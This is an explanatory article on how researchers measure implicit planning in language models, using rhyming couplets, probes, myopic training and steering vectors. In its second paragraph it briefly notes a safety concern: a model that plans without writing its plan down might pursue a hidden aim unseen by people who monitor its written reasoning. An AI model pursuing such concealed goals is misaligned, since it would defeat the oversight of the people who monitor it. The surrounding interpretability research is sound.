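# Implicit planning in small language models and how it is measured

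## What implicit planning is and why rhymes reveal it

Implicit planning is when a language model prepares for a later word in its internal activations, without writing out a plan. A language model produces text one small piece at a time and learns in training to predict only the next piece. Even so, at the start of a line of verse, its activations may already carry information about the word that will end the line, and that information may affect the words in between. The later word, or the class of words it comes from, is called the target.

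Researchers disagree about how far small models do this. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit planning a universal mechanism and reports it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which calls the same phenomenon "latent planning", tested one of the same model families and found the ability still at an early stage at 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen also study the question for safety reasons, because a model that planned well without writing anything down might pursue a hidden aim that people monitoring its written reasoning would not notice.

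### How a transformer produces a line

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special characters such as the line break. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

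Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two components. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at a single position. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that at layer $\ell$ and position $i$

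$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

where $h$ is the vector, $a$ is the contribution from attention and $m$ the contribution from the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described transformers in these terms. In *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, researchers found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them out. An experimenter can therefore inspect the vector at a chosen layer and position, or change it and watch what happens to the text.

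Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. As the model reads the first line of a couplet and the line break, it stores its results at those positions, where every word of the second line can use them. The two positions that matter most in the rhyme experiments are the last-word position, which is the token of the first line's final word, and the newline position, which is the line-break token that follows.

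Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), count positions from the newline, which is position 0. They call a layer and position a causally active planning site if replacing the vector there with the one from a run heading for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. A site whose vector merely contains information about the rhyme does not qualify.

### The Claude 3.5 Haiku study

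The rhyme experiments began in March 2025 with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

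Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected to see two parallel paths, one ensuring that the last word made sense and one ensuring that it rhymed, which would meet only at the end of the line.

To look for those paths, Lindsey and colleagues needed units they could interpret, but a single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. They therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses 30 million features to substitute for the model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many of them stand for one recognisable concept, such as a particular word. The team could then start from an output, here "rabbit", and trace back to the prompt through the features that had promoted it. This produces an attribution graph, a map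 of features and their effects on one another.

In the graph, features active on the token "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for rhyming with "eet/it/et". Those rhyming features activated features for candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted the output "rabbit".

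An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", found in a separate poem, the line could end in "green", which made sense but did not rhyme. They then repeated the intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, and it had an effect only at the newline.

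They also traced the word "like" to see whether "rabbit" had affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features at the newline promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the more striking part of the result because it indicates that the model had adapted the middle of the line to an ending it had not yet written.

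In a broader test on a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku normally ended the next line with "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines fit less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a couplet about a bot named Claude. One of the published successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", which may mean that the injected feature represented the animal as much as the word.

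### Why the result was hard to reproduce

The evidence of planning in the carrot couplet is strong because the interventions changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so it remained unclear how general the mechanism is. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the relevant features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. They present their case studies as existence proofs and acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased their choice of cases.

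Other groups could not rerun the original experiment because Anthropic had released neither the model's weights nor the transcoder. Jacopin (2026) adds in *Planning or Improvisation?* that replication is also harder because the test that moved the intervention from token to token used a single poem, and the published account gives no figure for how strongly the team steered the model. Maar and colleagues point out that training a replacement cross-layer transcoder takes days on a high-end graphics processor, even for one model of modest size. Anthropic estimated that a person then needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

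Researchers who moved to open models, whose weights anyone can download, used different methods. Maar and colleagues replaced transcoders with steering vectors, which they add to the residual stream to push the model towards a chosen rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the feature-based approach but used simpler transcoders that each replace one MLP.

### Forward and backward planning

The Haiku study found two kinds of planning, which can occur separately. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the target word at an early position, and this representation causes it to write the target later. The "rabbit" features at the newline are an example. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose intermediate words that make the target fit, such as "like a" before "starving rabbit".

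Planning is implicit if the model represents the plan in its hidden activations, and explicit if it writes the plan out, for example as reasoning steps before an answer.

These terms follow Maar and colleagues, although their own definition of forward planning is a little looser. It requires only that a representation at an earlier position encode properties of the later tokens. Causation comes in with their criterion for success, which has two parts:

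- the representation must play a causal role in producing the target;
- the intermediate tokens must make the target more likely.

A model can plan for a property of a later word, such as its sound, without choosing the word itself. If it holds the sound "-ight" at the end of the first line but hasn't settled on "night" or "light", it can count as planning for a rhyme family, the set of words that all rhyme with one another.

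Hanna and Ameisen write causation into the definition from the start. Suppose that a model has read an input of $n$ tokens. It plans for a token or concept $t$ only if it has a representation that meets two conditions:

- the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, so that $t$ is not simply the next token;
- the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one in which $t$ is a fitting continuation.

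Hanna and Ameisen give the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that can meet the forward condition but fail the backward one. A model may well have a representation of Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But it can predict the intervening "is" without representing the capital. Backward planning would require the Austin representation to be a cause of "is", which they consider unlikely.

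The definition excludes many cases in which a language model has information about what comes later, because much of the intervening text would often be the same without that information. An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls the definition "stringent", and the backward condition makes it so. That condition is also the harder one to measure, because most contexts allow many different words. "Illuminating the peaceful" leads naturally to "night", but "valley" would fit nearly as well.

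### Planning and improvisation

The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses the target only when its turn comes. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compare the two strategies on the carrot couplet. A model that plans has chosen "rabbit" before the second line begins and picks each word so that the line can end with it. A model that improvises writes "His hunger was like a starving" because those words make sense after a line about grabbing a carrot. It chooses "rabbit" only at the last position, because the word happens to suit a starving creature and rhyme with "grab it".

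Both strategies can produce the same line, so reading it cannot settle which one the model used. Nainani and colleagues gave the prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, but they found no evidence that the model planned it. The features that promoted "habit" had a causal effect only at the final token. The odd phrase "crunchy habit" is what one would expect from a model that reached the end of the line and needed a rhyme, though a poor plan could also produce it.

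Jacopin notes that changing the activations immediately before the last word can alter the rhyme even in a model that improvises, because the change acts directly on the next token. If changing earlier activations, such as those at the newline, alters the rhyme, that is much better evidence of planning.

Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argued that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument applies naturally to implicit planning, but respond that a couplet does not require principled reasoning. People plan ahead when they speak even though they are limited planners, and fairly simple programs generated rhymed verse well before today's models, so a rough heuristic could be enough. This makes implicit planning plausible in a small model, but only tests on particular models can show whether it happens.

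### Why rhymes and agreement words suit measurement

In most text, nobody can say in advance which later word a model might be preparing for. A couplet removes much of this uncertainty. If the first line ends in "fright", the second should end in "night", "light" or another word that rhymes, so the experimenter knows both the sound and where it should appear. Maar and colleagues say they chose rhyme because general principles predict the target word, but the tokens immediately before it do not determine it. Several words lie between the newline and the rhyme, where backward planning can be observed. A program can check the result against a word list or a pronouncing dictionary, and an experimenter can replace one rhyme family with another and see whether the line changes to match.

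Agreement words, whose form depends on a word that comes after them, such as "a" or "an", give a shorter and stricter test. Hanna and Ameisen prompt models with "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected noun is "accountant", so the article must be "an". In another of their tasks, four of five dogs leave, and the model has to write "is" rather than "are" before it gives the number remaining. A model with no information about the coming word can only default to the more common form.

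Rhyme tests and article tests have opposite weaknesses. In a couplet, the rhyme word is several words away, but it constrains the words before it only loosely, because many different lines could lead to "night". An article is either right or wrong for its noun, but it comes directly before that noun, so a correct choice shows planning over only a very short distance. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

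### What "small" means

The open models in these studies range from 0.6 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Jacopin studied four models at the bottom of this range, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and describes them as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nainani and colleagues used both the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has only been pre-trained, and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

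Maar and colleagues studied the widest range of models, 23 in all, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions where both existed. Hanna and Ameisen focused mainly on one family to isolate the effect of size. They analysed the internal features of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but tested only the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter model because their transcoders did not cover it.

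## Reading future words from hidden states

The most direct way to look for a planned word is to try to read it from the model's hidden states before the model writes it. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, here a later word, from a hidden state. They train the probe separately and leave the language model unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden state must contain information about the later word. This does not show that the model uses that information, and much of the dispute over these experiments is about how far a successful probe is evidence of planning.

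### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe for the token $k$ steps ahead takes the vector $h_{\ell,i}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ and computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{\ell,i} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector and a row, plus the matching entry of $b$, gives that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each training example pairs a vector from position $i$ with the token that the model wrote at position $i+k$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct token. Each combination of layer and distance $k$ needs its own probe. At $k=1$ the probe predicts the next token, which the model is computing anyway, so the cases relevant to planning begin at $k=2$.

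Researchers prefer linear probes because a more elaborate classifier might itself compute the later word from clues in the vector. Even a linear probe is large. Qwen3-32B has vectors of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so $W$ contains about 778 million weights. Flexible probes can reach high accuracy by memorising their training labels, so only accuracy on held-out examples counts. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined the memorisation problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

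The probe must also beat a baseline, because tokens such as "the" and the comma are so common that a guess based on frequency alone is often right. Such guesses are right even more often under top-5 scoring, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the five most probable. *Where's the Plan?* uses a unigram baseline, which ranks tokens by how often they occur in the models' completions and ignores the hidden vector. If a probe only matches this baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that the hidden vector encodes the particular word to come.

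Ma and Rui ran the test on ordinary text as a control for their rhyme experiments. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the results and scored them on about 21,000 positions from the other 200. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$, the number of tokens ahead, grew, and at $k=8$ the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer.

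### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Nearer tokens are easier to read from hidden states. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported in *Future Lens* that a single hidden state carries information about several upcoming tokens, which they predicted with linear approximations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues did not call this planning, which makes sense because a hidden state can contain information about later tokens even if the model has not prepared for them.

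Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for such information:

- pre-caching, in which the model computes something at the current position that does not help with the next token but will be useful later;
- breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

Suppose a model processing a story about a fishing trip represents the story's subject because this helps it predict the next word. The same representation also makes "boat" more predictable ten words later, although the model did nothing at the earlier position to prepare for that word. The representation would then be a breadcrumb, and a probe could predict "boat" from it as easily as from a plan.

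To separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues changed how the model learns. In ordinary training, the total loss is the sum of the losses $\ell_j$ at all positions $j$. The weights at work at position $i$ affect the loss there, but they also affect later losses, because later positions attend to position $i$. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the full gradient is

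$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ encourage pre-caching, since they reward computation at one position for lowering the loss at a later one. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without those terms. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training never shapes those positions to be useful later. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's loss. A large gap indicates pre-caching, while a small one means breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

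The first test of the method used an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. The model reads a series of random numbers $x_n$. With probability $p$ it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers, and otherwise it repeats $x_n$. A two-layer transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute each one as its number arrives and store it for later, even though the current output doesn't need it. The ordinary model did this, and a linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer. At $p=0.3$ the ordinary model's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

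On natural language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained four versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Version of GPT-2 | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Focused on the next token, with earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

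The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that benefit without any pre-caching. The ordinary model also gives up little to prepare for later tokens, since a model that can devote its computation to the next token improves on it by only 0.02. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the beginning of a text, where little earlier preparation was available, and fell behind as the text grew.

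Wu and colleagues tested the effect of size on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. They fine-tuned existing checkpoints, with or without the myopic restriction, instead of training from scratch. Even the myopic versions therefore started from weights produced by ordinary training, which could have made the gaps smaller.

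The result makes breadcrumbs a serious alternative explanation whenever a probe succeeds on a small model. Pre-caching is closer to planning but broader, because a model that stores a sine value for later use has prepared for a computation without choosing any target.

### Attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead than a few tokens. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, they probed the model's representation of a prompt, before it had written anything, for six attributes of its response. The structural attributes were the length of the answer and the number of steps in a mathematical solution. The content attributes were the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after reasoning about it. The other two were whether the model would answer a hard question correctly and whether its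 verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

The study covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. It used nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, which reached their best performance with 128 hidden units or fewer. The probes beat chance on all six attributes. Predicted lengths and step counts agreed more closely with the actual ones for the instruction-tuned models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well. In a separate comparison of models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models gave better results within each family, but size did not predict the results across families.

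Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. Predicting features of the response better than chance is weak evidence for this, because much about the response can be predicted from the prompt alone. For example, a request for an essay leads to a long response, and a hard problem takes more steps than an easy one. Dong and colleagues argue that the information builds up through the layers and so reflects learned computation rather than simple correlations. But the vector at the last prompt token starts out with information about that token alone, so any property of the whole prompt, including its difficulty, would have to build up in the same way.

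Dong and colleagues also tracked two attributes, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through each response. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as the model first outlining the response, then writing locally, word by word, until the accumulated text makes the attribute clearer. But they trained the probes on prompts and applied them to later positions, so the dip might mean only that the model stores the same information in a different form while writing.

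### The topic of the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) make the assumption behind this kind of work explicit in *ParaScopes*. Their "decodability hypothesis" is that a model plans at a given scale if its activations contain decodable information about content at that scale before the model generates it. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer a plan that is not there, and that a failed probe does not rule out a plan.

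The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and saved its residual stream activations at the double line break between two paragraphs. They then tried to recover the next paragraph from these activations in two ways. The first, which needs no training, inserts them into a copy of the model whose only input is a blank line, and that copy then generates text. The second uses a linear map from the activations to a text embedding, a vector that summarises a passage, which a separate decoder turns back into words.

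As a more informative baseline than chance, they gave the model a blank context plus the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph and measured how similar its continuation was to the original. A blank context alone scored 0.20, a blank context plus five tokens scored 0.50, and the full context scored 0.82. The inserted activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. By this measure, the activations at the line break provide about as much information about the coming paragraph as its first five tokens.

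Most of that information concerns the general subject. A language model used as a judge rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as being in at least a related field, compared with 4% for a blank context. Only 3% shared a moderate amount of detail with the original. Paragraphs generated from inserted activations matched the subject less often (43%) but shared that much detail more often (15%). When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of an entire response from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its broad subject.

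The timing of the information also counts against long-range planning. Pochinkov and colleagues applied the insertion method in Gemma-2-9B to each token around the break between paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call the model "relatively myopic" because it seems to represent the next paragraph mainly when it is about to begin it. Breadcrumbs could explain the information at that point as well as planning could, because the subject of a paragraph is useful for predicting its first word.

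### Mutual information and the planning horizon

A probe trained to predict later words adds some predictive power of its own. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this. They compressed the model's hidden states into short codes and measured how closely the codes for earlier and later computation depend on each other, instead of training a probe.

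An encoder network assigns each group of hidden vectors to one of a fixed set of codes. Training pushes it to choose codes from which a decoder can roughly reconstruct the vectors. One code, $Z_A$, summarises everything the model computed while reading the prefix, in all layers but the last. A second code, $Z_B$, summarises the final-layer vector from which the model predicts a later token. Counting how often each pair of codes occurs together gives their mutual information:

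$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is zero if the codes are independent and rises as knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest in the same experiment and plot it against the distance to the later token. If the curve stays high, the prefix computation still carries information about distant choices. They stress that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning and that only comparisons within one setting are meaningful. It is also averaged over a dataset, so it cannot show whether a model planned in a particular case.

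Researchers trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on artificial tasks. In the first task, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, where most constraints are local. Mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about one-fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

In the second task, the model received a graph as a list of connected nodes in random order and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The curve did not decline as it had in the first task. On short routes, with two nodes between start and goal, the prefix computation held more information about the second node than about the first. On longer routes, with four intermediate nodes, the amount of information stayed comparatively high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models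 work backwards from the goal, as a person might. The last intermediate node is the easiest to identify from the list because it must connect directly to the goal.

Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate nodes. When a model wrote one correct route, its prefix computation also held information about the other. In models trained in the usual way, there was 7.6 times as much information about this unused route as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. This is some of the better evidence that a next-token predictor can learn to look ahead when a task requires it. However, these models were trained specifically for this task, and the grammar results suggest that next-token predictors don't look far ahead when local rules are enough.

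### Probing couplets

A couplet falls between these tasks, because most of its constraints are local but the rhyme is not. For their main experiment, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets with varied topics and rhymes, and used 1,000 to train the probes and 200 to validate them. They removed the second line of each couplet and had the model under study write its own, always taking the most likely token. The probes then had to predict the final word of the model's own line. Ma and Rui measured how often the prediction matched exactly, and also measured rhyme accuracy, for which they counted any word that rhymes according to the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary.

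The researchers trained probes at the last-word position, at the newline and at positions within the second line. If the model forms a representation of the rhyme before it starts the line, the newline probe should do much better than the later ones. In the largest model of each family, both the newline probe and the last-word probe did much better than the later ones. The rhyme came eight tokens after the newline on average, so the fairest comparison in ordinary text is the probe at $k=8$. The newline probe was far more accurate than the $k=8$ probe, which had matched the frequency baseline.

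Part of this advantage may come from the narrower range of words that end a line of verse. Comparing probes within a couplet avoids this problem because they all predict the same word. Ma and Rui therefore measured the newline advantage, which is the accuracy at the newline minus the accuracy at the first generated position, at the layer where this difference was largest. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and Llama-3 models from 1 to 8 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, had a clear advantage.

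Ma and Rui take this as a sign that the representation emerges with scale. The Gemma-3 trend is strong, but the results for small models are harder to interpret. Choosing the layer with the largest difference inflates every estimate, which weakens the evidence that the smallest Gemma model has the representation. But 200 validation couplets are too few to rule out an advantage of several percentage points in the small Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. A small model might also score badly simply because it rhymes poorly. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smaller Qwen3 models often fail to rhyme, and if the second line does not rhyme, the first line gives the probe much less information.

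Ma and Rui point out that even a large newline advantage could arise without planning. If the model attends strongly to the first line's last word when it processes the newline, the newline vector will contain information about the rhyme even if no later computation uses it. They also note that the dictionary misses some valid rhymes and that Claude's couplets may have regularities a probe can exploit. When they replaced the newline vector during generation, only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes changed substantially.

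### Why a readable word may not be a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future token from a model's hidden states does not show that the model planned it. For example, a model might always write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Because the sequence is regular, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from any position, yet the model only has to add two each time. They also cite *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) as evidence that probes can decode information a model does not use.

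Mutual information does not solve this problem. If the counting model received prefixes of different lengths, each prefix would determine every later number, and mutual information could stay high at any distance. Couplets have a milder form of this regularity. A vector that records only "fright" lets a probe favour "night" and "light", because those words tend to end the next line. The probe would succeed even if the model were improvising, looking back at "fright" only when it reached the rhyme.

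A stricter test is to change the information and see whether the output changes with it. Hanna and Ameisen applied this test to Dong and colleagues' animal experiment. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. From 1,000 stories they kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually at least 600, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict the animal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) at every layer but the first. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5. The original finding was therefore replicated, at least in some models.

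Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the second prompt's last-token activations, at every layer, into the run on the first prompt. If the model had chosen its animal at that token and relied on that choice, it should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. The activations that predicted the animal had little effect on which animal the model wrote, perhaps because the model could still attend to the rest of the story and choose from there.

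This doesn't prove that the models had no plan. Llama-3-8B responded more often than the others, and Hanna and Ameisen accept that several features might contribute to the choice, in which case an experimenter would have to change them all. An intervention at the last token would also miss anything stored earlier in the prompt. But the models' sentences showed little sign of preparation. In one story about a father and daughter polishing their car, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing a fox.

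## Steering a model towards a different rhyme

Steering is the simplest way to change a model's activations and see the effect on a couplet. The experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at the end of the first line, lets the model write the second line as usual, and checks whether that line ends in a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues ran this test on 23 models, and it is central to their claim that implicit planning begins at 1 billion parameters.

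### The couplets and the models

The team chose ten rhyme families and named each after its usual spelling: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. They combined these into 20 of the 90 possible ordered pairs, such as -ing to -air. The first line ends in the first family of the pair, and the second family is the target. Each family's targets are the next two in the list, which wraps around at the end, so no pair appears in both directions.

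Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each rhyme family. Maar and colleagues randomly assigned 85 of these to a training set, used to estimate the steering vectors, and kept 20 for testing. They checked the training lines by hand and replaced any that ended in the wrong rhyme. In some families, too many lines ended in the same word. The team had found that balanced training data gave better vectors, so they discarded those training sets and had a newer Claude model list 17 rhyming words and write five lines ending in each.

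Qwen3-32B is the only model without a public base version, so the team tested only its instruction-tuned version. The team's original plan is on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable and research projects. The smallest model in the plan was Gemma-3-1B, and there was no Qwen3 model below 8 billion parameters. The final set leaves out a planned 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Maar later estimated that computing cost 600 to 800 dollars, very little for a study of this many models.

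### Building the steering vector

Each line goes into the model after the heading "A rhyming couplet:", and the experimenter records the residual stream vector at a chosen layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The position is either the last-word position or the newline position. Let $\bar{x}_A^{(\ell,i)}$ be the average of these vectors over the 85 training lines of family $A$. The vector for steering from family $A$ to family $B$ is then

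$$s_{A\to B}^{(\ell,i)} = 1.5\left(\bar{x}_B^{(\ell,i)}-\bar{x}_A^{(\ell,i)}\right)$$

Averaging and subtracting remove most of what the two sets of lines have in common, such as the heading and the fact that each is a line of verse. The result is mainly the difference between the rhymes. Maar and colleagues print this formula with sums instead of averages, which would make the vector 85 times as long, but their text describes an average difference.

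To steer the model, the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at that same layer and position while the model processes a test line:

$$h'_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell,i} + s_{A\to B}^{(\ell,i)}$$

The experimenter alters the vector at a single token, so the change can affect the words of the second line only because later positions attend to that token. The model's earlier layers have already processed the original vector there, so some information about the original rhyme remains available.

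In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number in each vector reflects the rhyme and the second reflects the subject of the line. Two training lines ending in -ing have the vectors $(1,4)$ and $(3,2)$, which average $(2,3)$. Two lines ending in -air have $(5,2)$ and $(7,4)$, which average $(6,3)$. Subtracting the -ing average from the -air average gives $(4,0)$, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives the steering vector $(6,0)$. A test line ending in "wing" has the vector $(1,5)$, and adding the steering vector changes it to $(7,5)$. Its first number is now typical of the -air lines, and its second is unchanged.

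The example also shows why balance matters. If most of the -air lines had ended in "chair" and described furniture, the two averages would also have differed in the second number. The vector would then have changed the subject along with the rhyme, and an experimenter could not have told which change had altered the line.

Steered lines often read naturally. After the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ right after "above", well before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues looked for backward planning with regeneration tests, which examine how far the earlier words prepare for the new ending.

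### The unsteered and steered fractions

Maar and colleagues sampled a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines in a rhyme family, which gave 1,000 couplets per family. The unsteered fraction is the share of these couplets whose two lines end in words from the same family. They identified rhymes using lists of all the words in each family, so near-rhymes did not count.

For each pair of families, the team generated another 1,000 couplets from the first family's test lines, this time with steering. The steered fraction is the share of these couplets that end in a word from the target family. With ten families and 20 pairs, the two measures together required 30,000 couplets per model, not counting those used to find the best layer.

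The steered fraction tests forward planning because the vector can redirect the rhyme only if the model uses information at that position to produce it. The unsteered fraction gives a baseline for judging the result. A model that rhymes only 40% of the time without steering is unlikely to reach a new target rhyme 80% of the time, so if its steered fraction is also close to 40%, the vector has redirected nearly all of its rhyming ability.

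A steered fraction should also exceed the rate at which the target rhyme appears by accident. That rate should be low, since a model has little reason to end a line in "chair" after one that ends in "wing". A random vector might stop the model from rhyming at all, but it should rarely produce one particular rhyme family. Jacopin ran a related check on smaller models by steering with transcoder features just before the rhyme word. In the two combinations of model and transcoder that responded best, the real features raised the probability of the target word to 0.48 and 0.85. With random features or directions, it never rose above 0.00007.

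A low steered fraction is harder to interpret than a high one. The model might not have planned the rhyme, the vector might be inaccurate, or the model might store the information at several positions when the experimenter has changed only one. A high fraction is also ambiguous, because steering at the last word may only change how the model reads the first rhyme word, as if the line had ended differently.

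### Results by size and tuning

Without steering, larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than their base versions. However, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, and slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has eight times as many parameters.

Steering at the last-word position changed the rhyme in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models, the fraction of lines with the intended rhyme was comparable with and without steering. It was substantially lower with steering only in the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which were also the weakest at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in far fewer models.

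The claim that planning starts at 1 billion parameters therefore depends heavily on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which rhymes unusually well for its size. The result for its base version was weak, but the base version may still plan, since a model that distinguishes rhymes less cleanly also gives a less accurate steering vector.

Maar and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning may strengthen planning, because their measures were higher in the tuned models. The steered fraction alone is weak evidence for this, because it depends on how often a model rhymes at all, and the tuned models already rhymed more often. For example, a model whose two fractions are 90% and 60% has a higher steered fraction than one with 40% and 38%, but the vector redirects a smaller share of its rhymes.

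In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui replicated the method with the largest model they had from each of three families. Steering at the last word worked in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model is more than twice as large as any that Maar and colleagues tested.

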